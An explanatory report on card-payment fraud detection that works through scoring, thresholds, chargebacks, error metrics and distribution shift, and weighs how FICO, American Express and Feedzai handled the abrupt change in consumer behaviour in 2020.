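# Fraud detection after an abrupt change in consumer behaviour: why models fail and what human review of uncertain cases achieves

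## How an online payment is scored, approved, reviewed or refused

Payment fraud detection means distinguishing a cardholder's own purchases from those somebody else makes with the cardholder's details. Credit card fraud cost more than 12.5 billion US dollars worldwide in 2024, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating fraud investigations. Shops and banks handle too many payments for people to inspect each one, so they sort most of them with statistical models fitted to records of past purchases. These models work while new purchases resemble old ones. In spring 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic kept people at home, honest customers abruptly changed what they bought and how they bought it, and models fitted to their old habits could wrongly classify their purchases as fraud.

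A common proposal is to have trained analysts review the payments that a model cannot clearly classify as fraudulent or legitimate. Whether this helps depends on when in the process they review a payment, what information they can see, and which mistakes the firm counts.

### From checkout to fraud score

Suppose a woman orders a $240 office chair from an online shop, pays with her own card and asks for delivery to her sister's address. This is a card-not-present purchase, made online or by phone, so the seller never handles the card and can't read its chip or ask for a PIN. The shop has the card number, the amount, an email address, two postal addresses and the IP address (the network address) of her computer.

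Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *ARMS*, describe what happens next in systems like those that their employer, the fraud-software firm Feedzai, runs for its clients. Software first turns the raw data into features, the quantities that the model takes as input. Some features summarise past activity, such as the number of transactions on the same card in the last hour. The model then maps the features, written **x**, to a fraud score, which expresses how likely the transaction is to be fraudulent. Feedzai's score lies between 0 and 1 and is typically an estimate of P(y = 1 | **x**), the probability of fraud given those features.

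This kind of model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes (here, fraudulent and genuine). To train it, the firm takes past transactions whose outcomes it knows and runs a procedure that adjusts the model until its scores fit those outcomes well. All of the model's information about thieves and honest customers comes from those records.

People at the firm or its clients write rules that convert the score into an action. A rule may refer to the score (accept any order below 0.5), to a feature (stop any order above a risky amount), or to a blacklist of cards and email addresses linked to past fraud. If several rules apply to an order and conflict, the system follows the one with the highest priority. It then approves the order, refuses it, or sends it to an analyst for a final decision.

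The score at which the treatment changes is the threshold. Stripe, a payments company, publishes the default thresholds of Radar, the product with which it scores payments for online merchants. In Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* the scale runs from 0 to 99, with elevated risk starting at 65 and high risk at 75. Radar blocks high-risk payments by default. It lets elevated-risk payments through, although merchants on some plans can put them in a review queue. So the chair goes straight through at a score of 23 and fails at 92, and at 68 it may end up in front of a person. (A 68 on such a scale ranks the order as riskier than a 60. It need not mean that 68 in 100 such orders are fraudulent.)

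### Who decides

The merchant, the fraud-software firm and the card issuer (the bank that gave the woman her card) all affect the result. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the merchant decides how strict to be by picking a risk setting, and Radar derives the blocking threshold from it. Stripe holds the merchant responsible for any payment it accepts, including those that turn out to be fraudulent.

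When Radar blocks a payment, Stripe never sends it to the card network, the system (such as Visa's or Mastercard's) that links the merchant's side to the issuer. The woman's bank therefore has no chance to approve the payment. If a payment is in the merchant's review queue, the network has already approved it, and the analyst is deciding whether the shop should keep the sale.

Issuers run their own detection on top of this, so either the shop or the bank can refuse a genuine purchase. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) divides the issuer's detection into two stages. The first runs in real time and has to finish within a hundred milliseconds. Because banks dislike blocking genuine payments, they set it up to raise few false alarms, which lets much of the fraud through. The second, slower stage runs after the purchase and uses more context from the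 card's earlier transactions. Its alerts go to human investigators, who block the card if they confirm fraud. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail banking system that alerts the customer first and passes the case to fraud specialists if the customer doesn't respond.

In this report, "human review" means a trained analyst's decision on a single transaction. People also rewrite rules, move thresholds and retrain models, which changes how the system treats every later transaction. The distinction matters when a company credits "people" with fixing a problem, because it could mean either kind of work.

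### What an analyst sees

Most of the analyst's job is gathering evidence. Stripe's *Risk insights* lists what Radar puts on the screen:

- whether the cardholder's name matches the email address
- how often payments associated with that email address have succeeded across Stripe's network
- the billing, delivery and IP locations
- other payments to the same business from the same card, IP address or customer

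Many different cards used from one IP address suggest card testing, in which a thief tries stolen numbers to find the ones that work. For the chair order, the analyst would see a delivery address that differs from the billing address, which could mean either theft or a present for a sister. A matching name and a long record of successful payments would make the present more likely.

The model has already used much of this information. Stripe describes the display as showing the risk factors behind Radar's score. An analyst may draw a better conclusion from the same facts, or may know something about the business that is missing from the data, but review does not necessarily add new evidence.

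Manual review is also slow. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a description of anti-fraud departments, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) at Booking.com say a manual investigation takes anything from minutes to days, and they treat the number a department can complete as a hard limit. Aparício and colleagues add that reviewers make mistakes and that review makes buying harder for honest customers. For banks, Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model*, cite a LexisNexis industry study in which manual review accounted for a quarter of the cost of fraud. A firm therefore has to choose which cases to review. It can pick the most suspicious or those where the model is least certain, and *FAA Framework* notes that real systems routinely include some transactions at random.

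### The chargeback

If a thief had instead used the woman's card details to order the chair, and the shop had approved and shipped the order, this would be a missed fraud, meaning a fraudulent transaction that is approved. Nobody at the shop would know about it yet.

The woman finds a charge she doesn't recognise and disputes it with her bank, the issuer. Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2023) describe what happens next. The issuer sends the dispute to the acquirer (the bank or processor that handles card payments for the shop), which passes it on to the shop. The shop either accepts the loss or sends back evidence that the purchase was genuine. The forced return of the money is called a chargeback. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, the disputed amount and a fee leave the shop's account as soon as the dispute opens, and the issuer alone decides the outcome.

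Card networks typically give cardholders 120 days from the payment to open a dispute. For a holiday or a concert, the 120 days generally start on the date of the event. The merchant then has 7 to 21 days to respond, and the issuer usually takes 60 to 75 days to decide. Merchants can learn of some suspected fraud sooner, because the networks require issuers to report suspicious payments and merchants receive these reports as early fraud warnings. Stripe finds that about 40% of the warnings on Visa and Mastercard payments become fraud disputes if the merchant doesn't refund the charge.

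If the shop can't rebut the dispute, it loses the money and usually the chair as well. However, Visa protects merchants from certain fraud disputes if they use Visa Secure and process the transaction correctly. Visa Secure checks at checkout whether the buyer is the rightful cardholder.

Visa processed a record 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Targets Fraud and Friction as Disputes Hit Record* (April 2026). That figure covers every kind of dispute, including complaints about goods that never arrived, so it isn't a count of frauds.

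Chargebacks supply the labels, "fraudulent" or "genuine", on which the firm trains and evaluates the model. These labels are decent but have known faults. A cardholder who doesn't recognise a confusing merchant name on a statement may report her own purchase as fraud, a cause that Visa lists alongside actual theft. Some fraud is never discovered, as Nesvijevskaia and colleagues point out, and stays in the records as genuine. The labels also arrive late (label delay), and a refused order can never produce a chargeback, so the firm usually doesn't learn whether the refusal was right (selective labels).

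### Counting the errors

In this invented example, a shop receives 100,000 orders a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 140 of the fraudulent orders and 0.95% of the 99,800 genuine ones, or about 948. The shop has no analysts and refuses every flagged order. The example also assumes that somebody knows whether each order is fraudulent, which is never true of a real shop.

| | Flagged and refused | Approved | Total |
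| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Genuine | 948 | 98,852 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,088 | 98,912 | 100,000 |

The 60 approved frauds are missed frauds. The 948 flagged genuine orders are false positives. A false positive is a genuine transaction that the system flags as suspicious, whatever happens to it afterwards. Because the shop refuses these orders, they are also false declines, which are genuine purchases refused as suspected fraud. If the shop hired analysts, a genuine order that they released would not be a false decline but would still count as a false positive. Aparício and colleagues likewise count a genuine order as a false positive if the system either declined it or sent it for review.

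Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged orders that are fraudulent, here 140 of 1,088, or about 13%. The shop therefore turns away nearly seven legitimate orders for each fraudulent one it stops.

That looks like a bad model, but most of the damage comes from the rarity of fraud. Write π for the share of orders that are fraudulent, r for recall and f for the false positive rate (the share of genuine orders flagged). Then

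precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

With π at 0.002, there are 499 genuine orders for each fraudulent one, so even an f below 1% produces far more false alarms than detected frauds. If one order in ten were fraudulent, the same r and f would give a precision of about 89%.

Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest customers. Stripe tells card issuers who use its scores that there is a trade-off between precision and recall. If the invented shop refused every order, its recall would be 100% but its precision would be only 0.2%. Recall therefore means little by itself, and researchers often report it at a stated false positive rate. The invented shop has a recall of 70% at a false positive rate of 0.95%.

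Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The shop gets 140 frauds and 98,852 genuine orders right, 98,992 in total, so its accuracy is about 99.0%. If it switched the model off and approved everything, it would make 200 mistakes a day instead of 1,008, and its accuracy would rise to 99.8%, even though it would stop no fraud. The rarer fraud is, the higher the accuracy of approving everything. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues make the same point with a fraud rate of 3%, at which a program that never flags anything is 97% accurate.

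Accuracy is misleading here because it weights both errors equally, although their costs differ. Tax and colleagues suggest measuring the cost of a false decline as the income lost from the blocked sale, and the cost of a missed fraud as the money lost to it. Compared with approving everything, the invented model prevents 140 frauds but causes 948 false declines. It saves money only if a missed fraud costs more than about 6.8 times as much as a false decline (948 divided by 140).

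Only some shops will clear that bar. Suppose every order is worth $100 and each chargeback carries a $15 fee. An electronics shop that pays $90 for the goods in each order loses $105 on a missed fraud and $10 on a false decline, so the model leaves it $5,220 a day better off. A clothing shop that pays $60 loses $75 on a missed fraud and $40 on a false decline, so the same model costs it $27,420 a day. The model is 99.0% accurate in both shops. These sums still overstate the model's value, because they count a false decline as one lost sale and ignore the customer who never comes back. Tax and colleagues warn that such damage, for instance to a firm's reputation, is hard to include in a cost formula.

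To judge a claim that a measure "restores accuracy" after a shock, readers therefore need the number of false declines, the number of missed frauds, and some idea of what each costs the firm, not just an accuracy figure.

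## Why unfamiliar but honest purchases look like fraud

The woman's chair order had one warning sign, a delivery address that differed from her billing address. A model treats this as a warning only because thieves in the shop's past records used a second address more often than honest customers did. If many honest customers start sending goods to relatives they can't visit, a second address becomes much weaker evidence of theft, but the model gives it the old weight until somebody changes the model.

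Distribution shift is any difference between the data a firm used to train a model and the data the model now receives. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as a change in the joint distribution p(**x**, y), the probability that an order has features **x** and true status y (fraudulent or genuine). There are two ways to write this distribution as a product:

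p(**x**, y) = p(y | **x**) p(**x**) = p(**x** | y) p(y)

In the first, p(**x**) is the share of all orders that have features **x**, and p(y | **x**) is the share of those orders that are fraudulent (or genuine). In the second, p(y) is the share of all orders that are fraudulent (or genuine), and p(**x** | y) is the share of those orders that have features **x**. The kinds of shift differ in which of these four quantities change.

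### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift the mix of orders changes, but each type of order is as risky as before:

p_old(y | **x**) = p_new(y | **x**) and p_old(**x**) ≠ p_new(**x**)

Suppose the shop starts sending every order below $50 to a separate payment provider, so its own model receives only the larger ones. The typical order is now bigger, but an order for a $240 chair with a given set of features is as likely to be fraudulent as before. A model that had learned p(y | **x**) perfectly would need no change. Real models learn it well only for kinds of orders with plenty of records, so they can still do badly if many of the new orders are of kinds that used to be rare.

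A change in the fraud rate, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, leaves the habits of both groups alone and changes only their relative numbers:

p_old(**x** | y) = p_new(**x** | y) and p_old(y) ≠ p_new(y)

This happens if thieves get a new batch of stolen card numbers and place twice as many of the same kinds of orders as before. The odds of fraud (fraudulent orders divided by genuine ones) then double for every type of order. If 10% of one type were fraudulent before, its odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, which makes about 18% fraudulent. The ranking of orders by risk doesn't change, and a firm that knows the new fraud rate can correct all its scores with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes.

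Concept drift is a change in what the features imply:

p_old(y | **x**) ≠ p_new(y | **x**)

If thieves discover that a shop emails gift cards within minutes of payment, the fraud rate among its $100 gift card orders may rise from one in 200 to one in 20. The model's scores for these orders will then be too low, however well it learned from the old records.

These categories overlap. When the fraud rate changes, p(y | **x**) generally changes too, so the stolen card numbers in the earlier example also cause concept drift. The terminology also varies, so two papers on concept drift may address different problems. Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer the term "concept shift" and use it only when either p(**x**) or p(y) stays fixed, while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution.

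### Honest customers can cause concept drift by themselves

When honest customers change their buying habits and fraud stays the same, Bayes' rule implies that the probability that a given purchase is fraudulent generally changes. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) illustrates concept drift with fraudsters who adapt their strategies, but gives seasonal changes in buying habits, with fraud unchanged, as an example of covariate shift, which a good model could survive. That classification is wrong in general, because covariate shift requires the probability of fraud for a given purchase to stay the same.

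For an order with features **x**, the rule gives

p(fraud | **x**) = p(**x** | fraud) p(fraud) / p(**x**)

p(genuine | **x**) = p(**x** | genuine) p(genuine) / p(**x**)

Dividing the first line by the second removes p(**x**):

p(fraud | **x**) / p(genuine | **x**) = [p(fraud) / p(genuine)] × [p(**x** | fraud) / p(**x** | genuine)]

The left side is the odds that an order of this type is fraudulent. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, before anyone looks at the features. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often thieves place such orders divided by how often honest customers do. If honest customers start placing them six times as often and nothing else changes, the odds of fraud fall to a sixth of their previous value.

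The invented shop has 200 fraudulent and 99,800 genuine orders a day. Let **x** stand for orders above $200, from a new device, to an address never used with the card. Thieves place 20 of these a day and honest customers place 180, so 10% are fraudulent. In the formula, the prior odds are 1 to 499. The likelihood ratio is about 55, because such orders make up 10% of fraudulent orders and 0.18% of genuine orders. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1 to 9, which is again 10%.

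Now customers have to stay at home. They place the same number of orders in total, but 1,080 a day are of this type instead of 180. Thieves still place 20 a day. The odds of fraud are now 20 to 1,080, or 1 to 54, so 1.8% of these orders are fraudulent.

The model still gives these orders a 10% probability of fraud, since their features are the same as before and nobody has retrained it. Before the change the model was calibrated for them, meaning that 10% of the orders it scored at 10% were fraudulent. Now it overstates the risk more than fivefold. This is concept drift, because p(fraud | **x**) has changed, even though thieves are behaving as before. It would be covariate shift only if fraudulent orders of this type had risen from 20 to 120 a day, in proportion to honest ones.

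*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Microsoft's fraud team, traces drift to changes in the fraud rate, the habits of good customers or the habits of fraudsters. Its example of a change in good customers' habits is a switch from one product to another after an advertising campaign.

Part of the disagreement is about causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class card fraud as a problem in which the features, here the user's behaviour, determine whether there is fraud. On that view it is natural to expect p(y | **x**) to stay the same when p(**x**) changes. *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) takes the opposite view of mobile phone fraud, treating legitimate users and fraudsters as two populations whose behaviour the system observes as a mixture. This seems a better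 description of payments too, because the thief has the card before he chooses what to buy, and its owner could have placed an identical order. Bayes' rule holds on either view, but if the two populations have separate habits, p(y | **x**) depends on both, and there is little reason to expect it to stay the same when one population's habits change.

A wrong score does damage only if it puts an order on the wrong side of the shop's threshold for refusal. The electronics shop from the earlier example loses $105 on a missed fraud and $10 on a false decline, so refusing an order pays if its probability of fraud is above about 8.7% (10 divided by 115). Refusing the 200 orders of this type used to save the shop $2,100 a day and cost it $1,800. After the shift, refusing all 1,100 still saves $2,100 a day but costs $10,800. The clothing shop loses $75 on a missed fraud and $40 on a false decline,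 so its threshold should be about 35%. It would approve these orders whether they scored 10% or 1.8%, so the error would make no difference. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls such shifts benign with respect to the model and notes that retraining may be unnecessary.

### The shop after the shift

The same reasoning applies to all of the shop's sales. Fawcett and Flach note that each population contains groups that behave differently, such as business users and teenagers. If these groups grow at different rates, the distribution of genuine purchases, p(**x** | genuine), changes, and the false positive rate can change even though the model is the same.

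Suppose the shop's honest customers place two kinds of order, familiar and unusual. The model flags 0.5% of the familiar ones and 5% of the unusual ones. Before the shift, 10% of genuine orders are unusual, so the false positive rate is

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.95%

which gives the 948 false positives a day in the earlier table. When customers have to stay at home, the unusual share rises to 60%:

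0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 0.5% = 3.2%

The electronics shop now refuses 3,194 genuine orders a day while catching the same 140 frauds, so precision falls from 13% to 4%. It turns away about 23 honest customers for each fraudster, up from about seven. Refusing flagged orders used to leave the shop $5,220 a day better off than approving everything, but now leaves it $17,240 a day worse off.

The example so far assumes that thieves have not changed their behaviour. Suppose the model catches 80% of frauds that follow an established pattern and 30% of those that follow a newer one, and that the newer pattern makes up a fifth of all fraud. Overall recall is then 70%, the same as the original figure. If thieves shift to the newer pattern until it makes up three fifths of all fraud, recall falls to 50%, and missed frauds rise from 60 to 100 a day.

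| Per day | Before | Honest customers change | Thieves change too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds caught | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| Frauds missed | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Genuine orders refused | 948 | 3,194 | 3,194 |
| Precision | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Accuracy drops by only 2.3 percentage points when false declines more than triple, and the extra 40 missed frauds don't change the figure when it is rounded to one decimal place.

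The table assumes that the model still flags 5% of unusual orders after the shift. That rate may change because different people place unusual orders in a lockdown, and their orders may look more or less suspicious than the earlier ones did.

Correcting the model can also increase missed fraud, even if thieves change nothing. In the earlier example, orders above $200 were 10% fraudulent and are now 1.8% fraudulent. If the electronics shop updates its model, these orders score below its threshold and it approves all 1,100. It stops refusing 1,080 honest customers a day, but it also lets through 20 thieves whom it used to stop. This is the right decision at those costs. However, even after the update, the features the shop has don't separate thieves from honest customers as well as they used to. To regain its earlier ability to tell them apart, the shop would need other information that still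 separates them.

### Which features lose their value first

The likelihood ratio gives a rough guide to which features will fail. A good warning sign is one that few honest customers show, but such signs can also weaken the most when honest customers change their behaviour. If half of honest customers already buy online, that share can at most double, so buying online can weaken as evidence of fraud by no more than a factor of two. If only 1% place three orders in a day, that share could rise to 20%, and the evidence would weaken by a factor of twenty.

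Honest people who suddenly have to stay at home are likely to show several of these signs. A customer who has always paid in shops with a chip and PIN starts buying online, and from different types of merchant. One feature that Lucas and Jurgovsky survey is "trading entropy", which measures how much a new purchase changes the spread of a customer's spending across merchants. A first order from an online grocer or a shop that sells dumbbells would change that spread.

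Frauds tend to come in bursts, so models often use the time since the last transaction or the number of transactions in the past day. A household that tries three websites because each has run out of something also produces a burst. Delivery addresses also change when people send shopping to their parents, or have deliveries sent home instead of to the office.

These signs also tend to arrive together. One change of habit may produce a new channel, a new merchant and a new address within a single order. In the old records that combination may have been rare among honest customers and fairly common among thieves, so the order can get a very high score even if each sign alone would not have been enough. (All this is an argument from how the features work. It isn't a measured ranking of which ones failed first in 2020.)

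A possible remedy is to compare each purchase with the customer's own history. The systems that Lucas and Jurgovsky describe summarise each cardholder's recent transactions, for example by their number and total value over the past day, week or month, and give the model these figures along with the details of the new purchase. This helps the model account for differences between customers, since a $900 order may be routine for one and highly unusual for another.

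Comparing customers with their own history helps less when everyone changes at once. Take a customer who used to place one online order every four weeks and now places two a week. Suppose the feature is this week's orders divided by her weekly average over the previous twelve weeks. In the first week of the new habit, it jumps to 8. By the fifth week it is down to 2.4, because the new orders have entered her average, and after twelve weeks it is back to 1. The feature returns to normal without retraining, but it is most misleading in the first weeks, when the shop also knows least about what is happening. Averaging over a shorter period would make the feature adapt faster but also make it noisier. New customers have no history to compare with.

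Whether such features hold up better depends on what changes. They should do well if the mix of customers changes but each person's habits don't, for instance when a shop gains many big spenders from a competitor. They should do badly at the start of a lockdown, when millions of people change their habits in the same week. So the design of the features alone can't settle whether Feedzai's models stayed robust in 2020, a claim the next section examines.

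Mao and colleagues instead fed the model a running measure of recent fraud. For each product, email domain, billing country and device group, their system calculates the fraud rate over the past four and eight weeks and updates it daily. It also calculates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which they call the weight of evidence. The model can then treat a product under attack as risky this month without treating it as permanently risky.

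They compared models with and without these features on purchases from two of Microsoft's business partners. With the false positive rate held at 0.5%, the features raised recall by 2.2% for one partner and 12.3% for the other (in relative terms). With recall held constant, the features cut the false positive rate by about 20% and 31%. The training and test transactions were random samples of the same data, so this was an easier test than an abrupt change would be. However, the team also reports that their model's performance dropped less on later data than an ordinary model's did.

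In principle, these features can follow honest customers as well as thieves. For the orders that fell from 10% to 1.8% fraudulent, a four-week fraud rate would be about 4.7% after one week and 1.8% after four. This works only if the shop approves enough of the orders to find out that they are genuine. If it refuses them all and records the refusals as fraud, the measured rate rises when it should fall. Mao and colleagues themselves warn that automatic refusals are doubtful evidence of fraud. Late chargebacks cause the opposite error, making recent transactions look safer than they are.

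### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

Tax and colleagues distinguish sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. In their account, thieves mostly cause gradual and incremental drift, because they shift towards whatever gets through. They also cause recurring drift when they retry old attacks to see if the defences are still there. Changes to the website itself tend to cause sudden drift. Tax and colleagues list COVID-19 as an example of natural drift, since honest customers weren't trying to beat the detection system.

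The speed of the change matters because every model is somewhat out of date. Suppose the shop's unusual orders had risen steadily from 10% to 60% of genuine trade over fifty weeks, and the model was always thirteen weeks behind. If each update fully corrected the model for the data available, the delay would add at most about 580 false positives a day, compared with about 2,250 for the overnight change.

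Recurring change is easier still, because old records already contain examples of it. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured it in three months of in-person card payments made in Belgium in 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier to predict which day a transaction came from. High accuracy meant that people had bought differently on those days. The 92 days fell into four groups that almost exactly matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays (with most Fridays), Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays.

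Lucas, Portier and colleagues added the type of day as an input to a fraud detection model. The average area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.199 to 0.204. The gain was tiny, and the result got worse in two of the five test weeks. More importantly, nobody could have done the same for lockdown days in March 2020, because the records contained no earlier lockdown to learn from.

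A sudden change in ordinary shopping can make a model much less accurate even when no criminals are involved. *The Silent Problem* (Bennett, Balusu and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that the grocery service Instacart's model for predicting whether shops had an item in stock fell from 93% to 61% accuracy as customers changed how they shopped. These figures don't apply to fraud detection.

A fraud model may also be unable at first to distinguish a wave of unusual honest orders from a wave of fraud. Tax and colleagues point out that until the labels arrive, a firm can detect concept drift only if the mix of orders changes as well. The shop's mix does change, with orders above $200 from new devices to new addresses rising from 200 a day to 1,100. If honest customers placed the extra 900, 1.8% of these orders are fraudulent and the shop should approve them, but if thieves placed them, 84% are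 fraudulent and it should refuse them. The count is the same in both cases, and if the thieves have copied these features well, nothing else in the model's inputs will separate the two. The shop therefore has to find out who placed at least some of the orders.

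## What banks and fraud-software firms reported from the pandemic

In spring 2020 real firms faced the same problem as the invented shop, and several later described what they did. Most of these accounts come from people who sell or run fraud models, and who spoke to journalists or wrote for their employers' websites. The accounts are good evidence of what staff noticed and how they reacted, but poor evidence of how well the reaction worked, because a firm that coped badly has little reason to advertise it and none of the firms below published before-and-after figures for false declines and missed frauds.

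### FICO raised a threshold

Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), best known for credit scores, also sells software that scores card payments for fraud. The software is used by 9,000 financial institutions to check payments on 2 billion cards, according to *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* (Dave, 2022), a Reuters report based largely on FICO's own account.

FICO had built its fraud model for conditions in which people shopped more in person than online. Card-not-present purchases, such as online orders, had also been fraudulent more often in the past, so when lockdowns sent honest customers online, their fraud scores, on a scale from 1 to 999, went up. FICO said the new scores would have led banks to refuse millions of legitimate purchases while people were rushing to buy household basics.

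FICO says that few purchases were refused in the end, thanks to a team of 20 analysts who monitor its systems worldwide. They receive an automatic alert when buying patterns change in ways that could mislead the model. Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, told Dave that habits were changing too fast to rewrite the model. FICO instead advised its US clients to raise the score above which they review and reject transactions from 850 to 900.

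Zoldi says raising the threshold from 850 to 900 spared clients from reviewing 67% of the legitimate transactions that scored above 850. That is a large saving of work, but FICO didn't say how much fraud scored between 850 and 900, where clients who followed the advice stopped looking for it.

To see why the missing number matters, suppose a bank has 3,000 genuine and 100 fraudulent payments a day that score above 850, and 20 of the fraudulent ones score between 850 and 900.

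| Per day | Threshold 850 | Threshold 900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine payments flagged | 3,000 | 990 |
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 100 | 80 |
| Total flagged | 3,100 | 1,070 |
| Precision | 3.2% | 7.5% |

The bank spares 2,010 honest customers and misses 20 frauds, a ratio of about 100 to one, which most banks would accept. The ratio would be worse if more fraud scored between 850 and 900, and outsiders don't know how much did.

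Zoldi also says that in the first six months of the pandemic, clients detected 25% more of total US fraud than would have been expected, and 60% more in the United Kingdom. The higher threshold can't have caused this directly. Every payment that scores above 900 also scores above 850, so with the same model and the same payments, raising the threshold flags the same frauds or fewer. If clients did catch more, something else must have changed.

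Raising the threshold may have made better use of analysts' time. Suppose the invented bank's staff can review 1,000 payments a day and take them in random order. With the threshold at 850, they review a third of the queue and find about 32 frauds. At 900, they review nearly all of it and find about 75. This fits Zoldi's remark that the change let clients concentrate on truly problematic cases. However, if staff were already starting with the highest scores, they would review the same 1,000 payments under either threshold, so the change would not help them.

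Banks may also have caught more fraud because there was more of it to catch, without getting any better at detecting it. In FICO's *New Data Shows 3x Jump in Medical Equipment Fraud*, Zoldi himself reports that US card purchases of medical equipment rose by 15% from March to May 2020, while fraud in that category tripled. The fraud rate was nearly back to normal in June. If the model gave every online purchase a higher score, fraudulent purchases also scored higher, which would push more of them over any fixed threshold.

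The claim is also hard to check for other reasons. Dave doesn't explain how FICO worked out what "would have been expected". "25% more of total fraud" could mean a larger share of all fraud or a larger amount. If it means a share, the expected share in the UK can't have been above 62.5%, because a 60% increase on that gives 100%. Oddly, the advice to move from 850 to 900 went to US clients, but the larger gain was in the UK. A control group of similar US clients who kept the threshold at 850 would have settled much of this, but FICO doesn't report one.

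The 20 analysts oversee software that covers 100 million cards for each of them, and the remedy Zoldi describes was to change one threshold, not to correct individual decisions. Staff at FICO's clients reviewed individual transactions, and the new threshold gave them fewer to review. The payments they stopped reviewing were the ones nearest the old threshold, which a policy of reviewing close calls would have sent to them. FICO's account is therefore not evidence for that policy. If anything, it suggests that the firm thought it better to approve those payments without review.

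A higher threshold works well if the scores of honest and fraudulent purchases have all risen together, but it can't correct the order in which the model ranks them, which had probably changed too. FICO's *COVID-19 Checklist for Banks* told clients that airlines, travel, hotels and entertainment no longer posed the same level of risk among online purchases. If a model scores a harmless grocery order at 910 and a thief's order at 880, raising the threshold to 900 releases the thief's order and still flags the grocery order.

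FICO's *Fraud & COVID-19* recommended assigning more fraud professionals to monitor card-not-present transactions. But FICO's *Top 5 Fraud Manager Considerations During COVID-19* advised considering whether to let software resolve more cases, because fewer staff were in the office and some might have trouble reaching the fraud systems from home. It also advised weighing the effect of refusals on customers for whom online shopping was perhaps the only safe kind.

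### American Express wrote exceptions and rebuilt its model

Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* describes how American Express staff were preparing to replace the company's in-house fraud model. The new model, Gen X, consists of more than 1,000 decision trees, each a series of questions such as whether the customer has visited this shop in the last six months. In February 2020 the team thought it was ready and expected to finish by March. Once lockdowns began, shoppers went from one supermarket to the next looking for things to stockpile, and people who used to shop in person bought pyjamas and prescriptions online. These changes triggered new fraud alerts.

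The modelling team decided to overhaul Gen X. Meanwhile, the fraud risk managers manually added overrides for certain types of transactions that the pre-pandemic model would probably flag as suspicious. Like FICO's new threshold, these overrides changed how the system treated a whole class of transactions. An override for a customer's first purchase at a supermarket, for example, would apply to every such purchase, including a thief's. The overrides therefore don't show what case-by-case human review achieves. Tech Brew gives no figures for how many payments they covered, how many honest customers they helped or how much fraud they let through.

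The overhaul should have taken about three months to build and roll out, but it took nearly a year, partly because computing capacity was short. Members of the Amex team say that Amazon Web Services, their cloud provider, didn't seem to have enough to meet the sudden demand, and that testing one new idea could take up to a month. (Amazon declined to share usage figures.) The team began working at weekends, when the servers were less busy. Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November 2020 and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. Amex therefore relied heavily on stopgaps for most of the first ten months of the pandemic.

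For some weeks that winter, Amex used two different models for different cardholders. This was close to a controlled experiment comparing the models, though it did not test human review. The only result Tech Brew reports is that the director, who was checking in with colleagues every week, heard of no big problems. Customers tend to complain when a shop turns down their card, so the lack of reported problems is some evidence that false declines were not a big problem. It is weaker evidence about missed fraud, which takes longer to discover.

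Two other Amex executives gave a calmer account in 2022. In American Banker's *Fraud and Security*, Nikhil Gupta, who works on fraud strategy, says that the company had to retrain its models but didn't have to change its strategies or algorithms overnight. He says it only had to "tinker a bit" with online purchases to avoid disrupting real customers. His colleague Paul Fertig recalls that travel spending went negative because refunds exceeded new bookings, and that fraud moved online as customers did. Fertig wasn't aware of any new types of card fraud, though Gupta remembers a brief rise in card testing.

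Both accounts can be true, since Gupta's team sits between the modellers and customer service, and a company can keep the same algorithm while refitting it to new data. But the two interviews give very different impressions of how bad spring 2020 was at American Express, and neither includes an error rate that would show which is more accurate.

### Feedzai said its models held up

Feedzai claimed that it had not needed to change its thresholds or rebuild its models. Almost three months into the crisis, Jaime Ferreira of Feedzai wrote that, with the same thresholds, alert rates had stayed flat and fraud detection was unchanged. He attributed this to the design of the models, which compare each card's activity with its own past, were trained on data that include peaks such as Black Friday, and use features that the software keeps updating with live transactions.

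Ferreira also argues that the lockdown exposed the models to few new patterns. Transactions fell steeply in every sector except groceries and alcohol, so the models mostly processed fewer transactions of familiar kinds. A Feedzai model would probably give a low fraud score to anything new, such as an unfamiliar type of merchant, because the great majority of its training examples were genuine. He says that, if anything, the company would worry more about missing fraud than about false positives.

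Ferreira's argument is mostly about the volume of transactions and doesn't discuss the shift in purchases from shops to websites, which caused FICO's trouble. Features based on a card's own past are also most misleading in the first weeks of a new habit. The point about low scores is reasonable for a purchase that is merely new, but less reassuring for one that looks like past fraud, such as a burst of online orders from somebody who used to pay in person.

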